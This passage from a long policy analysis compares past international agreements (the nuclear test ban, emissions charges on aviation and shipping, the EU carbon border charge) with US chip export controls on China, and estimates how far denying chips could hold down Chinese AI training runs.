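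In return, China agreed to help overcome opposition from India, which was blocking consensus on the treaty in Geneva. The talks there ended in August without agreement, and supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. China had carried out its last declared test on 29 July and begun a moratorium the next day. China and the United States both signed the treaty in September.

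China gave up more under the test ban than under the other agreements. It had carried out about 45 tests, roughly 2 percent of the more than 2,000 conducted worldwide, so it was forgoing further experiments with far less data than the United States or Russia had. The Congressional Research Service judged that China had "very little to lose" from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile guidelines, but did not include the test ban in that group. However, China stopped testing only after it had finished a last series, and it has never published how much it still hoped to learn. The ban might also have restrained China's neighbour India, but India refused to sign and tested in 1998.

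Leading by example worked slowly with China, which went on testing nuclear weapons for almost four years after the last American test. The United States could wait because a few more Chinese tests would not overturn its lead. A coalition that stopped its largest training runs could not wait nearly so long for a state some seven months behind.

### Thirty years of restraint without a treaty in force

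The test ban has never legally taken effect. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing: the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that the arsenal would stay reliable without testing. China says it supports the treaty, but its legislature has never approved it, most likely because Beijing is waiting for Washington. Neither has much to gain by ratifying first, since the treaty still could not take effect without the other missing states.

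States have nevertheless mostly behaved as though the test ban were in force. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea. A worldwide network of sensors, which operates even though the treaty is not in force, makes a sizeable test very hard to hide.

In 2026 restraint on nuclear testing is under strain. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and ordered US officials to start tests "on an equal basis". A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that on 6 February an American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China replied that it keeps to its moratorium.

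The accusation is hard to settle. The sensor network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and its operators found no sign of a test on that date. But the American official also accused China of preparing for tests in the hundreds of tons and of muffling explosions, which experts say can be done by setting them off in large underground caverns. The treaty allows inspections in such cases, under the voting rule that China and the United States negotiated in 1996, but only once it is in force.

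By September 2026 no nuclear power had openly resumed testing, and IPPNW considered all signatories compliant. Even so, the dispute over the 2020 test is a warning that a government may need little evidence to decide that others are cheating. The American official suggested that Chinese testing had prompted Trump's order. A limit on training would have the same weakness if runs were too small or too scattered for inspectors to notice. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together so that none has to go first.

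### American leverage or concern for image

Scholars disagree about why China changed. Evan Medeiros argues in his 2002 thesis and the book *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy had a "significant and enduring" influence. He says the United States taught Chinese officials to take the spread of weapons seriously, offered them incentives to join agreements and at times coerced them into keeping their commitments. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, puts more weight on China's concern for its image. In *Social States* (2008), he notes that the test ban constrained China's own weapons and that nobody offered China large incentives or threatened serious sanctions. He argues that China signed because its leaders wanted the approval that came with joining and feared being the one major power to wreck a treaty that most of the world supported.

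China kept its missile promises worst, even though the United States applied the most direct pressure there, which suggests that American rewards and penalties were not the main force behind its compliance. China had made those promises to one government, about guidelines that others had written, so few countries cared whether it broke them. Nearly the whole world was watching the test ban negotiations, and China gave way where it stood alone, most clearly in dropping the exception for peaceful explosions. The Congressional Research Service observed more generally that China tended to retreat from positions that left it isolated on important international issues.

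China promised to end new nuclear cooperation with Iran at the summit where Clinton agreed to open nuclear trade with China, so it had something specific to gain from the United States. Concern for image does not explain the promise, because no treaty required it and Russia was cooperating with Iran on a larger scale. That concern also did not stop China from testing nuclear weapons for years after the United States and Russia had stopped. It seems to have mattered most once China had to sign or refuse a finished treaty in public.

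The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Medeiros's thesis does not include the test ban among its four case studies, and in a 2001 article Medeiros credits world opinion with helping the United States and China to agree on the ban. In the same article, Medeiros attributes China's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly to changes in the wider world. American pressure better explains China's bilateral promises, while concern for its image better explains the test ban. A state may well respond to both, depending on which other states are paying attention and what it stands to lose.

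Both influences also depended on people inside the Chinese government who understood arms control. From the early 1980s, Stanford and other American institutions trained Chinese scientists, officers and diplomats in the subject, and some of them went on to set up research programmes in China. Medeiros found that these specialists helped both to draft China's commitments and to carry them out. The process took well over a decade, much longer than most proposals for AI allow.

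Medeiros also found a drawback to relying on American pressure. Because China had made its missile promises to the United States in exchange for favours, its officials came to treat some of the promises as political, to be kept only while relations were good. In September 1992, months after the first promise, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Some analysts believe that China increased its sales of weapons technology in retaliation. By 2001 it was linking its position on missile exports to American plans for missile defences in Taiwan. If China accepted a training limit mainly in exchange for American chips, it could easily come to use its compliance as leverage in the same disputes.

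## Emissions charges on aviation and shipping: large states that fought back

In the ozone and arms-control cases, the states under pressure mostly bargained. Two attempts to charge for emissions from international transport met much stronger resistance. The European Union began charging foreign airlines in 2012 and suspended the charge within a year, after China and the United States objected. Most voting members of the UN's shipping agency backed a charge on ships in 2025, but American threats helped stall it, and it was still not in force in December 2026.

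### The EU's charge on foreign flights

The EU's emissions trading system sets a falling cap on emissions from the industries it covers. Firms must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2008 the EU decided to include all flights to and from its airports, starting in January 2012. A Chinese airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt would need allowances for the whole journey, although most of it was over China and Russia. Airlines would get most of their allowances free. An airline that refused to take part would owe €100 for each missing allowance and could eventually lose the right to fly to Europe.

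Three American airlines and their trade association challenged the law in a London court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. On 21 December 2011 that court upheld the charge. It reasoned that an aircraft landing at a European airport is under EU jurisdiction, so the EU may set conditions for landing there, including ones that count emissions from outside its territory. The airlines had also argued that the charge was a type of fuel tax that aviation agreements forbid. The court disagreed because an airline's bill would depend on the market price of allowances and not directly on the fuel it burned.

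The ruling did not persuade the governments that objected. In February 2012 China's aviation regulator forbade Chinese airlines to join the scheme, or to raise fares because of it, without its permission. Later that month more than twenty states, including China, India, Russia and the United States, agreed in Moscow on a list of possible countermeasures. In March Airbus and its parent company said that China was holding back approval for dozens of long-haul jets, worth about $12 billion. The US Senate then passed a bill allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply.

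The EU announced in November 2012 that it would "stop the clock" on flights to and from other continents, months before any airline had to hand in allowances for them. Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme. President Obama signed the American bill two weeks after the announcement.

China's airline association estimated that the charge would cost about 800 million yuan ($125 million) in its first year, roughly a hundredth of the value of the reported Airbus orders that China had threatened. The comparison is rough, because delaying an order does less damage than cancelling it. But the damage would have been concentrated in Britain, France, Germany and Spain, where Airbus builds its aircraft, and Airbus and several European airlines wrote to those countries' leaders asking them to halt the scheme. The aviation charge put one of Europe's largest exporters at risk, whereas the ozone treaty's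 trade ban had protected its members' industries.

The law allowed the EU to exempt flights arriving from a country that had taken its own measures to cut those flights' emissions. No large country outside the EU used this option, probably because it left the EU to judge whether a foreign law was good enough.

### A weaker global scheme

The EU had made its suspension conditional on a global agreement, and in 2016 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, produced one. Airlines in this scheme, called CORSIA, can buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere rather than cut their own, and they need credits only for emissions above 85 percent of the 2019 level. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) puts the price of these credits at $10–22 per tonne, compared with €66–93 for an EU allowance.

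Joining CORSIA is voluntary until 2027, and the scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. A state that stays out therefore exempts every airline on its routes, including its own, and faces no penalty. China, India, Brazil and Russia all stayed out of the voluntary phases, which left about 60 percent of international aviation emissions covered, according to Brazzola's figures.

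India will take part in CORSIA from January 2027, according to Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027*, and so will China, according to CAPA's *China to participate in CORSIA for 2027 to 2029*. The airlines' trade body IATA expects the scheme to cover about 85 percent of emissions from then on, Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) reported. The EU's threat probably helped to produce the first global scheme, but the large outsiders got one that requires little of them, and they joined it late.

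The 2012 dispute still limits what the EU attempts. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed extending its own charge, from 2029, to departing flights that land within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. The charge would cover flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not to the United States, China, India or Brazil. Brazzola observes that the boundary excludes the routes where a full extension would do the most geopolitical damage. A campaigner quoted by GreenAir News complained that the plan would cover North Africa, which has relatively little traffic with Europe, and spare the two strongest objectors.

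Even this proposal met opposition. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although the plan would not charge flights to America. ICAO objected that the plan would undermine CORSIA. A European industry alliance had warned in a letter published by AVIONEWS that charging long-haul flights would provoke a stronger backlash than in 2012. In a statement on the Austrian Parliament's website, a group of EU governments had also defended the existing division, in which the EU charges flights inside Europe and CORSIA covers the rest.

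### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. Its Net-Zero Framework would require large ships to use steadily cleaner fuel or pay for emissions above a strict standard, with a higher charge above a second, looser standard. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, ships would pay $100 per tonne for emissions between the two standards and $380 per tonne for emissions above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries.

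The United States could not have avoided this charge by staying out of the framework. The Cato Institute's *The UN's Global Carbon Tax on Shipping*, which opposes the charge, points out that more than 99 percent of US international trade travels on foreign-flagged ships. TerraDaily reported that IMO conventions also let members inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that break the rules. The US government's best chance of avoiding the charge was therefore to stop the other members from adopting the framework.

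In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against supporters, but the framework still won approval by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Before the meeting to adopt it that October, American officials made more specific threats: tariffs, higher port fees, visa restrictions on sailors, sanctions on foreign officials and barring ships from American ports. A Finnish delegate told Dialogue Earth that the lobbying targeted small island states and the large flag states, where shipowners register their vessels.

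The voting rules helped the opponents. Adopting the framework required two-thirds of the voting parties to the shipping pollution treaty, but delaying it required only a simple majority, as Hoffmann and Bhatt explain in *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and won by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025).

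Flag states had influence beyond their votes. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing. Liberia has 16 percent of world tonnage and the Bahamas almost 4 percent. Both withdrew their support under American pressure, the Journal of Commerce reported. So even a two-thirds vote might not have been enough.

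Concerns about costs and funding contributed to the delay, along with American pressure. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea, which rely on imports or fear higher costs, wanted to know how the fund would distribute its money. Researchers at University College London estimated that the framework could raise transport costs for global trade by about 5 percent in 2028 and by at least 20 percent by 2035. Poor countries were being asked to accept higher prices before they knew what they would receive, whereas the ozone treaty's members had agreed on a budget and a reserve for newcomers before China and India joined.

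The charge would have cost each American only about $15 a year by 2030, according to Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*. They argue that the American government objected mainly to a tax that its own Treasury would neither collect nor spend. Losing access to American ports, by contrast, could threaten a small flag state's whole registry. The state would bear that loss alone, while everyone would share the benefits of lower emissions, and the framework had no way to compensate members that the United States punished. A coalition for a training limit would have the same weakness if an outsider could single out one chip-making member and the other members did not share its losses.

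### The shipping talks of 2026

The framework remained the main text for negotiation after the spring 2026 session. In September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*. The IMO had reserved 4 December for a possible adoption vote, but on 30 November it decided to use the day for further talks, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). By then, several delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty did not permit compulsory payments.

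The United States also renewed its threats. MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reports that Laura DiBella, chair of the Federal Maritime Commission, told the Financial Times she had warned large flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars". She pointed to Spain, which had closed its ports to American ships carrying cargo to Israel. According to *誰敢支持碳稅就制裁？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, her agency had proposed in October to charge Spanish ships $200,000 for each American port call and to restrict imports of Spanish perfume and cosmetics. These were still proposals, but they probably made the threat to the flag states more believable.

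The talks ended on 4 December without a vote. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to carry out the rules later (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members agreed instead on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

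Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes what the supporters gave up. The two standards would start as one and separate later, at a date still to be settled. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund, and earn returns on the investment. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this idea. A delegate close to the talks said nobody really knew how it would work and feared small islands would benefit last.

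DiBella said that the American government still opposed a carbon price but had softened its position too, after lobbying by the industry, which wants one global rule to replace a growing number of regional charges. The government had also realised that demand for biofuels would help American farmers. In both aviation and shipping, regional charges gave reluctant parties a reason to want a global rule, though they preferred a weak one.

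### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has had fewer difficulties with its carbon border charge, which entered its definitive phase in January 2026. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, so it is much narrower than the tariff on all goods in Nordhaus's climate club. European importers pay for the emissions from making these goods, at the price of EU emissions allowances. They may deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

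This deduction gives foreign governments a reason to charge for carbon themselves. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and EU allowances cost €80 each. Once the charge is fully phased in, the importer owes €160. If the exporting country already charges €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €120 and the exporting country's government keeps the other €40. The exporter's total cost need not rise, and the objection to paying a foreign treasury is much weaker. An agreement limiting AI training could similarly accept a non-member state's own law, if inspectors could confirm that the law set the same ceiling.

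Turkey is the clearest case of a country responding to the border charge. It sends about 40 percent of its exports to the EU. In July 2025 it passed a climate law that provides for a national emissions trading system, which Turkish officials openly linked to the border charge.

The evidence on China is weaker. In March 2025 China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the border charge covers. But it had begun regional trials in 2013 and announced a national market in 2015, six years before the Commission proposed the border charge. It had long planned to add heavy industry, and it sells only a small share of its steel to Europe. The border charge may have affected when and in what order China added industries, but it does not explain why China has a carbon market.

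India adopted rules for a carbon market in June 2023, a month after the border charge became EU law. The timing and the overlap in the sectors covered suggest that the charge had some influence. However, India had run a trading scheme for industrial energy efficiency since 2012, and parliament had passed the law behind the new market in December 2022. India also has domestic reasons to use less energy, and its government still attacks the border charge as a trade barrier.

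The border charge has also been harder to defy because European importers have to pay it. China could order its own airlines not to hand in allowances, but it has no such power over European importers. Outside states can still fight the charge in other ways. Russia brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and that August, as part of a wider trade deal, the United States obtained an EU promise of "additional flexibilities" in applying the charge.

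## American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The American controls on AI chips have lasted four years under two presidents, with several reversals, whereas the European Union suspended its charge on foreign airlines within a year. The controls restrict China's access to chips that it wants and cannot yet make in large enough numbers. They are the main evidence on what happens when a government uses the chokepoints in the AI supply chain against a large rival. But the United States designed them to keep its lead over China, not to secure a limit on training, so they show the effects of denying chips without also offering an incentive to join an agreement.

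### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses American exports. On 7 October 2022 it issued its first controls on advanced chips, the machines that make them and the computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter needs a licence to send these to China, and BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for the best chips.

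BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The National Law Review (2026) lists this figure for both the H100 and the later H200. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at either length, which lets BIS compare chips built for different kinds of work.

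The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, because China could otherwise import the machines and make its own chips. BIS widened the equipment controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The most important machine is ASML's extreme ultraviolet scanner, which China has never been able to buy. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines, and Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

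In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Memory now limits Chinese output of AI chips more than anything else. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built its best 2025 chip with processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. It has apparently switched to a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can supply in bulk for half of the chips it expects to ship in 2026.

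These foreign suppliers don't ship from American ports, so BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad needs an American licence if it comes directly from American technology or software, or from a factory whose key equipment does. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers most of the world's advanced chips. The December 2024 package added two more rules of this kind, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A controlled chip also stays under American jurisdiction after a foreign firm builds it into a server.

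In practice, the United States needs the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate with its chip controls, because their firms make machines that China would otherwise buy in place of American ones. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the 2023 equipment rule as an apparent attempt to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The three countries' controls still do not fully match. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee in favour of stricter controls, Feith (2026) complained that Dutch and Japanese firms continue to sell China tools, parts and servicing, and that American firms use loopholes to export from their plants abroad. The Dutch firm ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

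During the Cold War the United States coordinated export controls with its allies through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that began work in 1950 and grew to 17 members. CoCom kept common lists of goods that its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception. It had no treaty and no penalties, so it relied on each member to enforce the lists at home. That enforcement failed in the early 1980s, when a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994. The arrangement that replaced it includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales, so Washington now has to bargain with each ally separately. The chip controls require far fewer countries to cooperate, but they are harder to sustain because China is among the largest customers of the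 affected firms, whereas CoCom's members sold fairly little to the Soviet bloc.

### From the first rule to the Diffusion Rule

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed fast chips with slower links and sold them to China. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on processing power relative to the chip's area. It also required licenses for exports to 43 more countries, to stop chips from reaching China through them, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

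In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and it also controlled the weights (the learned internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it put 18 countries in a top tier, set allocations for others, and created special authorisations for data centres that met security conditions. It came closer than any other American rule to using chips as an incentive, but it offered them to third countries in return for security, not restraint in training.

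The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It had no replacement ready. The Biden administration had folded some older restrictions into the rule, and Feith believes that this opened a gap that let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers full of Nvidia's newest chips, called Blackwell, which the firms still could not import into China. After a year of confusion, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries had stayed in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

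### The H20 and H200 sales

The administration also changed its policy on which chips China could buy directly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just within the 2023 rule. The government blocked sales of the chip to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese exports of rare earths, which are used in strong magnets. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, as quoted in Greenbot's *U.S. clears Nvidia to resume AI chip shipments to China*.

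In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big* (2025) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 BIS wrote the policy into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. One condition is that a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States.

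Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese firms, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The approved chips were Nvidia H200s and a comparable chip from its American rival AMD. Since an H200 scores the same as an H100, they would have given China about as much new compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Very few of the chips arrived. A Commerce official said in July that shipments had barely begun, which seems to be partly because Beijing was reluctant to let its firms buy them. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

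The approvals probably damaged American credibility more than the American lead. They gave Beijing reason to lower $q$, the term in the joining condition for its estimate of the chance that a threatened penalty will be imposed and last. Because the United States traded chips for magnets in July and for a share of revenue in December, it can expect China to wait for another offer.

Congress is trying to make the policy harder to reverse. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century:

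- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then impose controls on foreign firms directly.

Such laws would make a coalition's threat to deny chips more believable, but they would also keep a president from offering to lift the ban as part of a bargain.

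### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, renting chips was a simpler way for Chinese developers to get around the controls than buying them. After the 2023 rule, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nothing is shipped to the user.

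The best-known customer is Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relays a report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had used Blackwell-generation servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* describes Kimi K3 as one of the main reasons for the rule that followed.

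That rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. Being aware of a high probability of such access counts as knowing. The supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them, and if the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the licence requirement.

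The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), a data centre that begins renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get it. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

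The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so by its terms a Chinese company could still rent them there. It also exempts compute used only to recommend products or content. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, and that Congress never passed one. A court could decide that BIS needs such a law to restrict remote access.

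### How much compute China has

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share understates the compute its developers could use, because chips they rent in Malaysia are counted as Malaysian.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined processing performance of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at most. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

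The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave a lower estimate in an October 2025 forecast that Feith presented to the Senate. It put Huawei's 2026 output at between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is a top Blackwell chip), or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million forecast for the United States. The difference from Epoch AI's figure probably comes largely from foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would also be around 1 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions, with two million Huawei chips in 2026, and still arrived at only 4 percent.

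Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, but trade records also suggest substantial smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme along the same route.

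The controls leak badly, but the leaks have not closed the gap in computing power. Two million H100-equivalents is less than a tenth of what Nvidia alone will produce in 2026.

### What the shortage does to Chinese developers

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that they are short of chips, according to Feith. The shortage has usually been worst in running models for customers, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025, when Moonshot joked that its new Kimi K2 was painfully slow. A year later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3. It reportedly had to combine capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers to train that model, because none had enough Blackwell chips on its own, and large servers with Chinese chips had waiting times of up to six months.

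These complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, though companies that want more chips have some reason to exaggerate. They also show that developers short of chips slow their service to customers first. Doing so can keep a training run going, so a shortage may weaken Chinese AI companies as businesses well before it stops them from training a frontier model.

Losing foreign data centres may affect training more directly. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, and capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship model could be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips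 in Indonesia, and Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list.

The doubling is one company's worst-case forecast. BIS can still grant licences, and Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe. Moonshot also relies more on compute rented abroad than most of its rivals do, so the figure should not be generalised to China as a whole.

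American developers are also blocking distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same sources blame this for part of the delay at Moonshot and at its rival Z.AI, whose next flagship has missed its planned release. In the terms of Gan's model, both the follower's own research and what leaks to the follower came under pressure in late 2026, and the two effects will be hard to separate.

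### What denial can prevent

The new threshold for rented compute can serve as a unit for measuring how much training such controls could stop. Dividing a TPP score by 16 gives a chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly use in training. Twelve million TPP is therefore 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the peak speed of about 758 H100s. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of their peak. The time they need for 10²⁴ FLOP is then

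$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 39\ \text{days}$$

A Chinese developer could stay just under the licensing threshold and still reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in less than six weeks. (The treaty's notes imply chips running at nearly peak speed.) A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take 116 days.

The same method gives an upper limit on what Huawei's entire 2026 output could train if pooled in one cluster for 90 days, again at 40 percent of peak.

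| Chips | Peak speed, FLOP per second | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, the licensing threshold | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| Huawei, 62,000 B300-equivalents | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 5 hours |
| Huawei, 160,000 B300-equivalents | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2 hours |
| Huawei, 880,000 H100-equivalents | 8.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 48 minutes |
| Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents | 2.3 × 10²² | 7.1 × 10²⁸ | 2 minutes |

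The B300's official score of 54,000 is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for most training. The table instead uses its 16-bit speed of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as the earlier B200's. If the Institute for Progress defined its unit by the 4-bit speed, the two rows in B300-equivalents should be 50% larger. Nvidia's row is probably too high because 4-bit speeds inflate the figures for its newest chips the most.

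Nobody would pool a year's chips in this way. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips have the slower memory, which makes them better suited to running models than training them. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and many firms compete for the chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's in Tennessee.

None of this matters for a low ceiling, however, because the margin is so large. Even if Epoch AI's estimate is reduced to exclude every chip with the slower memory, efficiency is halved to 20 percent, and a single developer gets only a tenth of what remains, that developer could still perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or 77 times the draft treaty's limit. Reaching that limit in 90 days would take about 640 Ascend 950s at 40 percent efficiency, roughly one in every 2,300 of the chips that Huawei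 expects to make this year. Preventing that would require denying China almost every chip, and China already has some two million H100-equivalents.

By these estimates, the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 could do in one week what Huawei's would need half a year to do. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 for about eleven months. Denying China chips can therefore slow its largest runs a great deal and make each failed experiment a serious loss of computing time, but on its own it could only keep those runs below a very high limit. Holding a large state to a low limit requires knowing what its existing chips are doing, which in practice requires that state's consent.

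### A lead, not a limit

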